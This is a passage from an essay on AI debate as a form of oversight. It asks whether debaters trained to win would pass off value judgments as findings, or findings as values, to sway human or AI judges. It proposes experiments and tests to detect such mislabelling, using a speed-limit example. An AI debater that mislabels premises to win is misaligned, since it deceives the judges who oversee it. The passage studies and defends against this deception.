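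In another condition, judges read a debate about one question and then answered a related one. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which the researchers took as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the 58.4% did not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and its confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the data are compatible with no transfer. Bowman hopes that judges will stop falling for a fallacy once debaters have exposed it often enough, but without transfer, a judge who sees one false label exposed may not recognize the next one in a different debate.

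The AI judges' results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers gave judges a true or false general belief to start from, GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while most other models showed no significant gain. Debate sometimes strengthened the false belief. When GPT-5.2 started from one, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

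Each debater in this experiment also had to argue consistently from one general position, because the researchers worried that the debaters would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up saying the same thing in different terms. Without such a rule, debaters could more easily switch between the factual and evaluative meanings of a phrase like "not a safe speed".

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage,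 and the judge tended to relay the critic's objection without checking it.

By analogy, an opponent's objection to a label would help only if the opponent recognizes false labels better than the judge does and the judge checks the objection. In the speed-limit debate, the judge could do this by asking what study might show that a death is worth 100,000 hours. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings, and leave open whether it holds where no program can verify the answer. They also found that a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. This might not hold for labels, because a debater falsely accused of mislabeling needs a chance to reply.

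### An experiment that would measure relabeling directly

A direct experiment would need to test whether debaters relabel values as facts, or facts as values, more often when it helps them, and whether this changes the verdict. The design proposed below borrows from the studies above.

Researchers could write about a hundred policy cases like the speed-limit example, each with two options and a fact sheet. Having written the cases, they would know which premises evidence can settle and which bridge premise each side needs. They should analyse borderline premises separately, so that disagreements about the correct label don't obscure the main result.

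They would then vary whether a false label helps the debater. The debater would read in some versions that the judge shares its values, and in others that she rejects them. The fact sheet would support the debater's side in some versions and count against it in others. The earlier calculation suggests that a debater will pass off values as facts mostly when the judge rejects its bridge premise, and facts as values mostly when the evidence is unfavourable. A debater that is just speaking loosely should mislabel premises about equally often in every version.

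A separate experiment could test the effect of rewards by having the same model debate with instructions to inform the judge, with instructions to win, and after training on judges' verdicts. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. If training made no difference, either the incentive is weaker than the calculation implies or the training was too short to teach the habit.

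The main outcome would be the share of premises that debaters put in the wrong category, with separate counts for values presented as facts and facts presented as values. Annotators would decide whether a debater presented each premise as a finding, as a value or without a clear label, without knowing whether a false label would have helped the debater. Other annotators would check which category the premise belongs to. Three annotators could label each premise, with a label counting if at least two agree, as Li and colleagues did to validate their value annotator. Language models could take over some of this work if they prove reliable enough.

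The number of debates researchers need depends on the size of the effect they are trying to detect. Suppose debaters mislabel 11% of premises when mislabeling doesn't help them and 18% when it does. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 400 premises in each condition. They would need more than that because premises from the same debate resemble one another.

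To test whether false labels pay, the researchers could take a single speech and change only the label and the opponent's response:

| Version | Supporter of 30 km/h | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | "I believe a death prevented is worth more than 100,000 hours." | Does not mention the label |
| False label | "Research shows a death prevented is worth more than 100,000 hours." | Does not mention the label |
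| False label, fair objection | "Research shows a death prevented is worth more than 100,000 hours." | "No study can show that. It is a value judgment." |
| Honest label, unfair objection | "I believe a death prevented is worth more than 100,000 hours." | "That is an empirical claim, and my opponent cites no study." |

Each judge would read only one version, so that an objection in one debate doesn't alert her to the label in another. The difference between the first two win rates is how much a debater gains by mislabeling the premise when nobody objects. The other two versions show how much of that gain a fair objection removes, and how much an unfair objection lowers an honest debater's win rate.

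After giving her verdict, each judge would say which premises rested on evidence. The judges' answers would provide an estimate of *d*, the chance that a judge catches a false label. They would give only a rough idea of *a* and *c*, the debater's chances of winning when the judge misses the label and when she catches it, because judges who catch false labels may differ from the others in ways that affect their verdicts, such as how carefully they read.

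Several controls follow from the earlier experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that the judge favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, so both sides should write their speeches simultaneously and the researchers should swap the order in which judges read them. All versions should be about the same length. The researchers should record judges' opinions beforehand and choose cases on which they disagree, because labels can hardly affect a verdict that a judge would give regardless of what she read. They should test several debater models, because assistants differed widely in how much they mirrored users, and report results for human and AI judges separately. Some judges should read only the supporter's speech, as in consultancy, which would show how many false labels judges catch without an opponent's help.

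## Which tests expose a mislabeled premise, and where do they fail?

Annotators in the experiment just described would have to decide which premises are factual and which are value claims. A judge would have to do the same whenever one debater accused the other of mislabeling a premise. Five tests can help, most of them from philosophy, but no published study appears to have measured how well the full set works on AI debates.

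### Writing out the argument until the conclusion follows

To run this test, you write down the conclusion, including any "should", and every premise the debater stated. If someone could accept all the premises and reject the conclusion without contradicting herself, a premise is missing. You then add the weakest premise that makes the conclusion follow, and check whether it is a factual claim or a value claim.

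When the debater says the evidence shows that 30 is the right limit, someone could accept the 4 deaths and the 400,000 hours and still reject that conclusion, so the test exposes the bridge premise about 100,000 hours per death. Strictly, the argument also needs the premise that the city should adopt any change whose benefits outweigh its harms. Without it, a resident could agree that the lives are worth more than the hours and still think that the city has no right to delay some people for the benefit of others.

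Both additions are value claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, distinguishes evaluations of outcomes from evaluations of actions. The exchange rate between lives and hours evaluates outcomes, while the rule about what the city should adopt evaluates an action. Two debaters who argue only about the rate may both take the rule for granted, so writing out the argument can reveal a value that neither would have challenged.

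The test relies on the logical claim that purely factual premises never entail an evaluative conclusion. Philosophers later named this claim "Hume's Law" after David Hume, who noticed an unexplained step from "is" to "ought". In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he found this deduction "altogether inconceivable", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* recounts. Commentators disagree about whether Hume himself held the general claim, but the test does not depend on the answer. On one rival reading, he meant only that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to discover virtue and vice, and can afterwards infer some moral conclusions from facts.

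The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* restricts the law to non-trivial arguments, since some trivial arguments do validly derive a "should" from a fact. For example, "the lower limit would prevent 4 deaths" entails that either the lower limit would prevent 4 deaths or the city should adopt it. This conclusion contains a "should" but gives nobody a reason to change the limit.

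Once the bridge premise is explicit, the judge can weigh it along with the others. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) describe a system in which AI agents debate contested questions and rate the strength of each belief from 0 to 1. No claim can be rated higher than its weakest premise. If a judge rated the two speed-limit figures 0.9 each and the bridge premise 0.5, the conclusion could be rated no higher than 0.5, however good the traffic studies were.

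People may also be less willing to accept a premise once someone states it. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, describe a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters rarely challenged the contestable claims the slogans implied, but they immediately resisted pilot versions that stated the same claims outright. The examples were mostly factual claims, such as that the left would introduce property taxes, so the study supports the test only indirectly.

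An argument's missing premise may be a factual claim rather than a value. "Deaths fell after Spain lowered its speed limits, so the lower limits saved lives" omits the premise that nothing else caused the fall. That premise is factual, and doubtful because of the pandemic. Alexandrova quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's general point that scientific theories always go beyond the evidence for them, so they don't follow from it deductively either. An opponent who calls a missing premise a value without showing that it is one may therefore be passing off a fact as a value.

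Any argument becomes valid if someone closes its gap with the premise "if the other premises are true, then so is the conclusion." In the speed-limit case, that premise would be "if a limit of 30 would prevent 4 deaths and add 400,000 hours of travel time, the city should adopt it." This is a value claim, so the judge learns that the argument needs one, but not that it depends on how many added hours are worth accepting to prevent a death.

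Pastor and Oostdijk tried to prevent such empty additions in their study of unstated premises in 1,482 political tweets by letting annotators add a premise only if it fitted a recognizable pattern of reasoning. For example, one tweet accused someone of mandating a useless vaccine and said that they should go to jail. It fits the pattern "this act is wrong, you did it, so you deserve condemnation", but leaves out the premise that the act is wrong. Even so, annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets contained arguments with unstated parts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

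An opponent may also add a sillier premise than the debater had in mind, such as that no amount of delay could outweigh a death. The instructions for comparing reconstructions in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) allow a bridging premise only if the original argument clearly implied it. This protects debaters from a straw man. But if the debater never had a premise in mind, a faithful reconstruction has to leave the gap open, and the simplest remedy is to ask the debater to fill it.

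### Giving two people the same evidence

If two well-informed people could accept the same evidence, make no factual or logical mistake, and still disagree about a premise, it is a value claim. Two councillors may both accept that a speed limit of 30 would prevent 4 deaths and add 400,000 hours of travel time, but disagree about whether preventing the deaths justifies the extra hours. More crash data wouldn't help, because neither doubts the data. But if one says the lower limit would prevent 4 deaths and the other says it would prevent none, they disagree about a fact, and at least one of them is wrong.

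The condition about mistakes is essential because disagreement alone doesn't show that a premise is a value claim. People can disagree about anything, including the age of the Earth. Agreement doesn't show that a premise is factual, either. Everyone in Pielke's auditorium wants to survive the tornado, but the claim that they ought to survive is still a value judgment.

The test works less well when evidence is thin. Two traffic engineers may read the same studies, and one may predict that the new limit will prevent 2 deaths while the other predicts 6, because they make different assumptions about how many drivers will obey it. Neither has reasoned badly, but the question is still factual. To classify it correctly, the judge has to imagine evidence that nobody has collected, such as speed measurements from every street, and ask whether the engineers would agree if they had it. On a technical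 question, this takes expertise that the debaters have and she may not.

### Changing the value and keeping the facts

The value-swap test holds the 4 deaths and the 400,000 hours of delay fixed and changes only how much preventing a death is worth. At 80,000 hours per death, preventing four is worth 320,000 hours, which is less than the delay, so the lower limit isn't justified. At 120,000 hours per death, preventing four is worth 480,000 hours, so the lower limit is justified. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends partly on a value, which a debater who credits the evidence alone has left out.

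The test can also show that a value premise hardly matters in practice. Suppose the lower limit took up only 4,000 hours of people's time a year. It would then be worthwhile as long as preventing a death was worth more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. "The evidence favours 30" would still omit that premise, but almost nobody would dispute it.

Facts can still matter when swapping the value changes the verdict. If preventing a death is worth 120,000 hours but the lower limit would prevent only 3 deaths, the benefit falls to 360,000 hours and the limit fails again. A debater who concludes from the value-swap test that the speed limit "comes down to values" dismisses the factual half of the argument.

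Whoever chooses which numbers to try can also rig the result. A supporter of 30 who tries only 110,000, 130,000 and 150,000 hours will find that the conclusion never changes. Reporting the break-even point, 100,000 hours, is safer because the judge can compare it with her own view. Even then, the test does not cover value choices that went into the figures, such as whether a bus passenger's delay counts as much as a driver's.

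Some people will refuse to name a number. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. He argues that assuming people have a utility function, a single scale that ranks everything they care about, is itself a value commitment. On this view, anyone who converts deaths into hours has made a value commitment before choosing a rate. The tester can change the principle instead: "choose whatever has the best total" leads to 30 or 50 depending on the rate, while "never accept a preventable death to save time" leads to 30 however many hours are at stake.

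Giovannelli and Kent's system allows a similar swap for an AI judge. Users can choose one of six ethical systems and a system of logic for the model that evaluates the arguments. In their experiments, this model's value system determined the overall course of the debates. But they warn that giving ethics a weight of zero does not remove the values a language model absorbed in training, so changing an AI judge's ethical system may not fully replace its values.

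### Asking what observation would settle the claim

The main defence against a debater who passes off a fact as a value is to restate the claim plainly and ask what people would observe if it were true and if it were false. If the answers differ, the claim is factual, even if nobody has checked.

The city could test whether slower traffic saves lives, even if a debater says the answer "depends on how you feel about cars." It could lower the limit on a randomly chosen half of its residential streets and count deaths on both halves for long enough. If deaths fell no further on the slower streets, the claim that the lower limit saves lives would lose support, however anyone felt about cars. The count couldn't test the bridge premise, because people would observe the same crashes and delays whether preventing a death were worth 90,000 hours or 110,000.

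A debater can get around this test by naming an observation that settles a related claim instead. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) studied the effects of the US government's 1987 decision to let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In 21 states that raised the limit, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. They reasoned that these states must have valued the hours more than the lives. Valuing the time at the average wage, they estimated the saving at $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, an upper bound on the value of a life.

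A supporter of 30 might say that economists have measured the value of a life at 125,000 hours, so a delay of 100,000 hours is clearly worth it. This mistakes an upper bound for an estimate. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's further estimates were generally lower, and very imprecise. Even an exact figure would only describe the exchange that states accepted, which doesn't show that they should have accepted it. Princeton University quoted Ashenfelter as saying that people deny anyone can put a value on a life, "but we do it all the time." He is right, but that doesn't show which value is correct.

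Spizzirri makes a similar point about AI systems that learn values from records of human choices, which show what people chose but not what they ought to have chosen. So the observation a debater names has to show whether the argument's premise is true, not just what people chose, paid or said they preferred.

A premise can be factual even if nobody can afford the observation that would test it. Wagner's questions about very low doses of a chemical are an example, because the experiments that would answer them are too expensive to run. Labeling such a premise correctly may therefore leave the judge with no usable answer.

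### Making the debater switch sides

A side-swap test shows whether a debater's labeling of a premise as fact or value depends on the side it argues, but not which label is correct. The debater argues for 30 from the fact sheet, then for 50 from the same sheet, with no memory of the first debate. The tester then compares how the debater labeled the premises that appear in both transcripts, including the bridge premise.

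The closest human evidence is the partisan error in Mettler and Mondak's survey, but each respondent was on only one side. A person who argued both sides would remember the first argument while making the second, whereas researchers can have a language model argue the second side with no memory of the first.

Whoever runs the test also has to repeat it, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. A debater that picks between the two labels at random and argues each side once will switch labels in a way that suits its side a quarter of the time, so one contradictory pair is weak evidence of strategy. With 50 debates on each side, how often such a debater uses a given label would differ between the sides by 20 percentage points or more only about one time in twenty.

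Now suppose the debater calls the bridge premise factual in 36 of the 50 debates in which it argues for 30, and in 14 of the 50 in which it argues for 50. That 44-point gap is far larger than chance would explain. Researchers can also compare pairs of debates. The debater's labels would differ in about 40% of pairs from the same side and about 60% of pairs from opposite sides. If the side made no difference, the two rates would be about equal. The direction of the gap also matters, because a strategic debater would call the premise factual more often when that label helps.

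A debater that is consistently wrong will pass this test. One that always treats willingness to pay as the definition of value, like the Treasury economist in Alexandrova's example, would say on both sides that the evidence settles the matter. The debater may also avoid the premise on one side, which leaves nothing to compare. A judge who sees a single debate can't run the test herself, so someone else has to rerun the debates and give her the results.

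### Predictions and vague thresholds

The premise that the lower limit would prevent 4 deaths a year is a prediction, and nobody can observe the deaths that would otherwise have happened. Suppose 20 people die on the city's streets in a typical year. Chance alone usually moves the count by four or five, so a year with 16 deaths would prove little. To tell an average of 16 from an average of 20, the city would need at least ten years of records from before the new limit and ten from after, and traffic would change for other reasons in the meantime.

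Mettler and Mondak classify predictions as borderline because current data can't settle them. One of their examples is the claim that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism. In a debate, it is better to treat predictions as factual claims with uncertain answers. Otherwise, a debater could dismiss every forecast of a policy's effects as opinion, and those effects are the main thing a judge can learn about the policy from evidence.

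Vague thresholds need different treatment. The statement that the Islamic State lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017 was fairly safe to call factual, because the group had lost 95% by the end of that year. If it had lost 20%, people could have agreed on that figure and still disagreed about whether it was significant. Replacing the vague word with a number removes most of the problem. If a debater says "the delay is about twenty seconds a day per driver" instead of "the delay is minor", the judge can decide for herself whether that is minor. If she hears only "minor", she may never ask for the number. Mettler and Mondak worry that a voter who takes "unemployment is too high" for a fact will see no need to find out what the rate is.

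### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some words are harder to replace with numbers. Calling an act "cruel" both describes and condemns it. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such concepts "thick". "Safe" and "healthy" often work the same way in policy debates.

Philippa Foot used thick terms to challenge the gap between "is" and "ought". She argued that if someone causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that the behaviour was rude. "Rude" expresses condemnation, so an evaluation seems to follow from a factual premise without a bridge premise. A debater could argue in the same way that driving at 50 km/h is dangerous because pedestrians often die in crashes at that speed.

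A common reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the same reasoning would lead from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and from there to "this is bad in a certain way." Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can accept that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it. The reply isn't conclusive, because refusing to use a word doesn't show that it fails to apply. If someone accepts that something is a dried plum but won't call it a prune, it is still a prune.

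A judge doesn't have to resolve this dispute. If "dangerous" only restates the crash figures, the debater still needs a premise about how much danger the city should tolerate. If it means the danger is intolerable, the debater has to defend that as a value claim.

It may be impossible to completely separate the factual and evaluative parts of a word like "safe". John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't understand the point of praising or condemning something with a word couldn't learn from a neutral description which new cases insiders would apply it to. Likewise, there may be no list of measurements that captures everything residents mean by a safe street. The judge can do without a full translation and ask what the debater means by "safe" in this argument.

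### Definitions that keep the approval

Asking for a definition has its own risk, because a debater can change what a word describes while keeping the attitude it conveys. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a persuasive definition. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* explains it with his example of two people discussing a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he is poorly educated and makes few literary references. The other replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and so has deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker still uses "culture" as praise, but no longer uses it to describe education and literary knowledge.

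Debaters could do the same with "safe". The supporter of 30 might define a safe street as one on which nobody dies, and the supporter of 50 as one on which drivers who follow the rules rarely crash. Under either definition, observation can settle whether a street is safe, so the claim passes as factual, even though choosing the definition is a value judgment. Replacing the word with its definition exposes that choice. "The city should make its streets safe" sounds obvious, but "the city should lower the limit on every street where anyone dies" is open to argument.

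"Healthy" can cover even more. Alexandrova quotes the World Health Organization's 1946 definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and not merely the absence of disease. A debater using this definition could call 30 the healthier limit because neighbours talk more on quiet streets, even if it didn't reduce illness. A judge who didn't know the definition would probably take the claim to mean that fewer people would fall ill.

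ICAR's article objects that Stevenson describes only the second speaker as persuading. The first speaker also uses a definition of culture to influence how people see the friend, but that definition looks neutral because it is traditional. A judge who suspected only new definitions would therefore favour whichever debater relied on the customary one. A better warning sign is a definition tailored to one case. A side-swap can test for this by showing whether the debater keeps the same definition of "safe" when it argues for 50.

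### Deciding how much proof is enough

Values can also affect how much evidence a debater demands. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. He would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. *Inductive Risk* quotes a similar view from Heather Douglas, who wants scientists to weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly."

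In the speed-limit case, the standard of proof depends on the bridge premise. Suppose the lower limit has a probability *q* of preventing 4 deaths a year, otherwise prevents none, and causes 400,000 hours of delay either way. If preventing a death is worth *V* hours, the expected benefit is 4*qV* hours, which exceeds the delay when *q* > 100,000/*V*.

| Worth of preventing one death (*V*) | Confidence needed to favour 30 |
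|---|---|
| 120,000 hours | 83% |
| 200,000 hours | 50% |
| 500,000 hours | 20% |

A debater who says the city should keep the limit at 50 until someone proves the effect with 95% confidence therefore in effect values preventing a death at only about 105,000 hours. A judge who values lives more highly would act on much weaker evidence, so the objection that "the effect has not been proven" depends on a value judgment, even though it sounds like a report on the studies.

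One objection is that scientists can avoid the value judgment by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and leaving the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about that probability, which requires the same kind of decision. Isaac Levi objected that only decisions about how to act depend on values in this way, and that scientists need only decide what to believe. Either way, the judge should ask for an estimate and its uncertainty instead of a verdict of "proven" or "unproven". She can then apply her own value for *V*.

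### If values are facts

The tests concern only whether observation can settle a claim, so they still apply if moral realists are right that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In that case, "preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay" may state a fact, and it seems unfair to accuse a debater of mislabeling it just for calling it true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there can be an important gap between "is" and "ought" even if values are a special kind of fact. A realist debater can therefore insist that the premise is true, provided it doesn't claim that crash studies show this.

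Some realists identify goodness with something measurable, such as happiness. They could argue that an observation would settle the premise, because researchers could compare the happiness people lose in traffic with the happiness a death takes away. But that argument would depend on the claim that only happiness matters. A judge who also cares about fairness could reject that claim without disputing any measurement, so the debater still has to state it.

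Calling a premise a value claim doesn't imply that nobody can be wrong about it. Whether people can be wrong about values is contested in ethics, and a debater who dismisses the bridge premise as "just a value" assumes without argument that they can't.

### True facts that mislead

Testing labels won't catch a debater who tells the truth selectively. Suppose the debater supporting the 30 km/h limit says that 97 fewer people died on Spain's urban roads, correctly labels this a fact, and openly states its bridge premise, but doesn't mention the pandemic. Every label is right. Writing out the argument might prompt someone to ask what else could have reduced deaths, but only someone who knows about that year's traffic can supply the missing fact.

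A debater can also select more subtly, through the choice of units. A yearly delay of 400,000 hours is also about twenty seconds a day for each of 200,000 drivers, or about 46 years of human time every year. All three descriptions are accurate, but each makes the delay feel different. The choice of measure can matter even more, because it determines what a study can find. Alexandrova notes that a life-satisfaction questionnaire can't identify someone who is doing well but constantly complains, nor can a measure of pleasant feelings identify a tortured artist who is doing well. A debater who chooses between such measures can report every result truthfully and still exclude the people who would weaken its case.

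Researchers could extend the side-swap test to compare which facts a debater mentions on each side. But a debater is supposed to present the evidence for its own side, so a difference would not show that it had done anything wrong.

### The case for a third label

If judges can only label a claim "fact" or "value", they have to misclassify part of any mixed claim, probably the factual part if they behave like the survey respondents. A third label, "mixed or disputed", would let a judge evaluate the parts separately. It would also help an honest debater, who would otherwise have to choose between two labels that the opponent could attack.

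Debaters should label a premise "mixed" or "disputed" only if they can't split it into separate claims of fact and value. For example, "50 is not a safe speed" splits into a claim about crashes and a claim about how many deaths the city should tolerate. "Mixed" would cover claims such as "the lower limit would improve residents' well-being", where the value choice is part of the measurement. "Disputed" would cover claims that careful people still classify differently after applying the tests. In both cases, the debater should have to state what evidence bears on the claim and what standard it is using.

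Debaters can misuse the third label too. The supporter of 30 could call the bridge premise "mixed" so that the crash statistics make it seem more credible. The supporter of 50 could call the 4 deaths "disputed" and get much of the benefit of calling them a matter of opinion. To limit this, "disputed" must mean that people disagree about whether the premise is a fact or a value, not about the answer. If one engineer predicts 2 deaths prevented and another predicts 6, they disagree about the answer, but the premise is still factual.

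Overuse would also give judges little reason to take the label seriously. Suppose 10 of every 100 premises really are mixed or disputed, and debaters give that label to all 10 and to 30 of the other 90. Three quarters of its uses would then be wrong. Side-swaps could reveal some of this abuse. For example, a debater that calls the number of deaths "disputed" only when it argues for 50 is still passing off a fact as something else.

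## How reliably can language models detect mislabeled premises?

The judge who would apply these tests in an AI debate is often a language model, and researchers would probably also need one as an annotator to count false labels in thousands of transcripts. In either role, the model would have to recognize stated value claims, notice unstated bridge premises, and tell strategic labels from careless ones. So far, researchers appear to have tested models only on related tasks.

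### Sorting news sentences

CheckThat! is a recurring competition for software that helps with fact-checking. In one of its 2025 tasks, teams built systems to label sentences from news articles as objective or subjective. The organizers scored each system by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels. The F1 score for a label combines how often the system was right when it used that label with the share of sentences deserving the label that it found. A perfect system scores 1.

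*CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) lists the best scores as 0.85 in German, 0.81 in English, Italian and Romanian, 0.69 in Arabic and Polish, 0.64 in Ukrainian and 0.51 in Greek. The winning Italian entry, described in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (Sahitaj, Li and colleagues, 2025), used the model o3-mini with 14 written rules for telling the two kinds of sentence apart.

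Some apparent errors by the models may be mistakes in the official labels. In the Arabic data, Elbouanani and colleagues found that a sentence urging people to unite against "the enemy" was labeled objective, while an announcement of a World Cup broadcast was labeled subjective. Their systems scored below 0.55 on this data during development, but the score rose to 0.65 when a native speaker on the team relabeled a small part of it.

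The same team also had models debate the label. One copy of GPT-4o-mini explained why a sentence was subjective, another explained why it was objective, and a third decided. This scored 0.77 in English, compared with 0.76 for a single copy given six labeled examples. The judge found 72% of the subjective sentences, compared with 60% for the single copy, but only 62% of the sentences it called subjective were subjective, compared with 69%. The team did not use debate in its final entry. Each debater wrote one explanation, was not rewarded for winning, and could reject its assigned label if it was certain the label was wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurate a judge would be when a debater is rewarded for getting a false label accepted.

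Even a perfect score on this task would not make a system a good judge of premises. The rules that Elbouanani and colleagues put in their prompts count factual information as objective even when it is controversial, which suits debates well. But they also count predictions as subjective, treat intensifiers such as "so" as signs of subjectivity, and count any sentence that only reports what someone said as objective. In the speed-limit debate, these rules would have odd results:

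| Sentence | Label under the rules | What it is in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| "The lower limit would prevent 4 deaths a year." | Subjective, as a prediction | A factual claim |
| "The city's safety officer said that 30 is the right limit." | Objective, as reported speech | A factual claim about the officer, used to introduce a value claim |
| "Preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay." | Subjective, as an evaluation | A value claim |

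The rule about reported speech makes sense for news, where the question is whether the journalist is giving an opinion. In a debate, it would let a debater pass off any value as a fact by quoting someone who states it. The rules classify the bridge premise correctly, but a system that has learned to look for emotional or emphatic words might miss it because it reads like a measurement.

People also have trouble with calm wording. Sahitaj and colleagues examined 20 English sentences that annotators had disagreed on. Some contained neutral-sounding phrases with strong political associations, such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and others put an insult such as "Treason Lobby" into an ordinary declarative sentence.

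Another of the team's methods might be more useful for debates. A model rewrites a sentence both as an opinion and as a factual statement, then decides which version better preserves the original meaning. A purely factual version of "the evidence shows that 30 is the right limit" could include the deaths and the hours but would have to omit the recommendation, which would show that the original contained a value claim. Nobody appears to have tried this on debate transcripts.

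### Words like "must" and "ought"

Models also rely on particular words when they look for obligations. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences expressed an obligation. One set described duties that come with a role, such as a father keeping his children's emergency contacts up to date at their school. The other described everyday situations that the researchers counted as involving no obligation. They tested each set with and without "must", "ought to", "should" and "have to".

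Adding these expressions raised the share of sentences in which GPT-4o found an obligation from 6% to 99% for sentences about duties, and from 2% to 98% for everyday ones. People reacted to the expressions too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the average rating of the everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 for people and from 0.10 to 4.90 for GPT-4o.

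These results suggest, but don't show, that a model may miss value claims that lack such words. "Preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay" is a value claim that contains none of them. A debater trained on verdicts could learn to leave such words out without changing what it recommends.

This inference is open to doubt. GPT-4o's answer may have been reasonable, since a sentence saying that a father updates his children's contact details doesn't say that he has to. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B, found obligations in at least 90% of the sentences about duties even without explicit words of obligation. An obligation is also only one kind of value claim, and the value annotator that Li and colleagues used on debates found most of the values that people had marked. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may depend less on these words.

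The opposite mistake, reading a factual claim as a value judgment, is easier to predict. "Deaths should fall by 4 a year" is a forecast, but a model judging the debate might react to the word "should" and read it as a demand. That misreading would help an opponent who wanted to dismiss the forecast as a matter of values.

Park and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy. They showed the models two sentences that expressed obligations and two that didn't, chosen so that words like "must" were a poor guide, and asked them to explain each answer. Across six models, the share of everyday sentences wrongly classified as obligations fell from 88% to 28% on average, while the models still recognized 95% of the real obligations. Developers could prepare a judge for policy debates in a similar way, by showing it value claims that contain no "ought" and forecasts that contain "should".

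### When a fact is part of an argument

A debater can cite a study and let the judge supply the unstated value. To notice this, a model must first recognize that a factual sentence is being used in an argument. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in models from Llama to GPT-5.2.

The models classified sentences on eight controversial topics, including abortion and nuclear energy, as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators 78.0% of the time. It agreed 91.9% of the time on a second collection, which contained only arguments, so the only options were for and against. These figures rose to 80.4% and 92.4% when the model answered the same question in four different wordings and the most common answer was used. Ties went to the answer the model was more certain of.

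Pietroń and colleagues attributed 2,030 errors to models reading a factual or statistical statement too literally and missing its purpose. One such statement reported a study in which students at schools without uniforms had higher self-perception scores than students at schools with them. Annotators had classified it as an argument against uniforms, but the open model gpt-oss-120b classified it as no argument. That model made about 1,222 of these errors, while GPT-5.2 rarely made them.

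But gpt-oss-120b's answer was defensible, because the sentence about uniforms is a factual claim. It counts against uniforms only if schools ought to care about self-perception scores more than about whatever uniforms achieve. The annotators supplied this bridge premise without writing it down, and the benchmark scored models as correct when they did the same. GPT-5.2's better performance therefore doesn't show that it detected a missing premise. It may have supplied the premise as automatically as the annotators did, and a judge that does this makes it easier for a debater to pass off a value as a fact.

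Recognizing a statement's purpose is also less of a problem in a debate, because the judge knows which side each debater is on. She still needs to know what connects the uniform study to the conclusion. Researchers could test whether models can identify that connection by asking them to write out the missing premise and having people check whether it is the right one.

The models' most common error in the study was the opposite one, labeling neutral sentences as arguments. A model that does this might treat an ordinary report of crash figures as hidden advocacy. Part of the disagreement was about borderline sentences. One annotator reviewed 442 of GPT-5.2's answers about abortion that differed from the original labels and considered 205 of the sentences borderline. The annotator changed the original label for 90 of these, and 83 of the new labels matched the model's. The annotator still counted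 355 of the 442 answers as real errors. Pietroń and colleagues describe the review as a limited pilot, too small to support firm conclusions.

### When a model rules on an objection

A debater may help the judge by pointing out a premise missing from the opponent's argument, but the judge still has to tell good objections from bad ones. Giovannelli and Kent had o4-mini judge objections in debates about free will, in which it also played both debaters, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist". For each objection and reply, the adjudicator scored both sides from 0 to 1 on logic, ethics or both. A side won the exchange if it led by at least about 0.15, and the adjudicator left closer exchanges unresolved.

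The adjudicator upheld 58.6% of objections when it considered logic alone, and 63.7% when it gave equal weight to logic and Kantian ethics, which emphasizes human autonomy. When it considered ethics alone, it upheld only about 13% and left 73.2% unresolved, because most of the objections had nothing to do with ethics.

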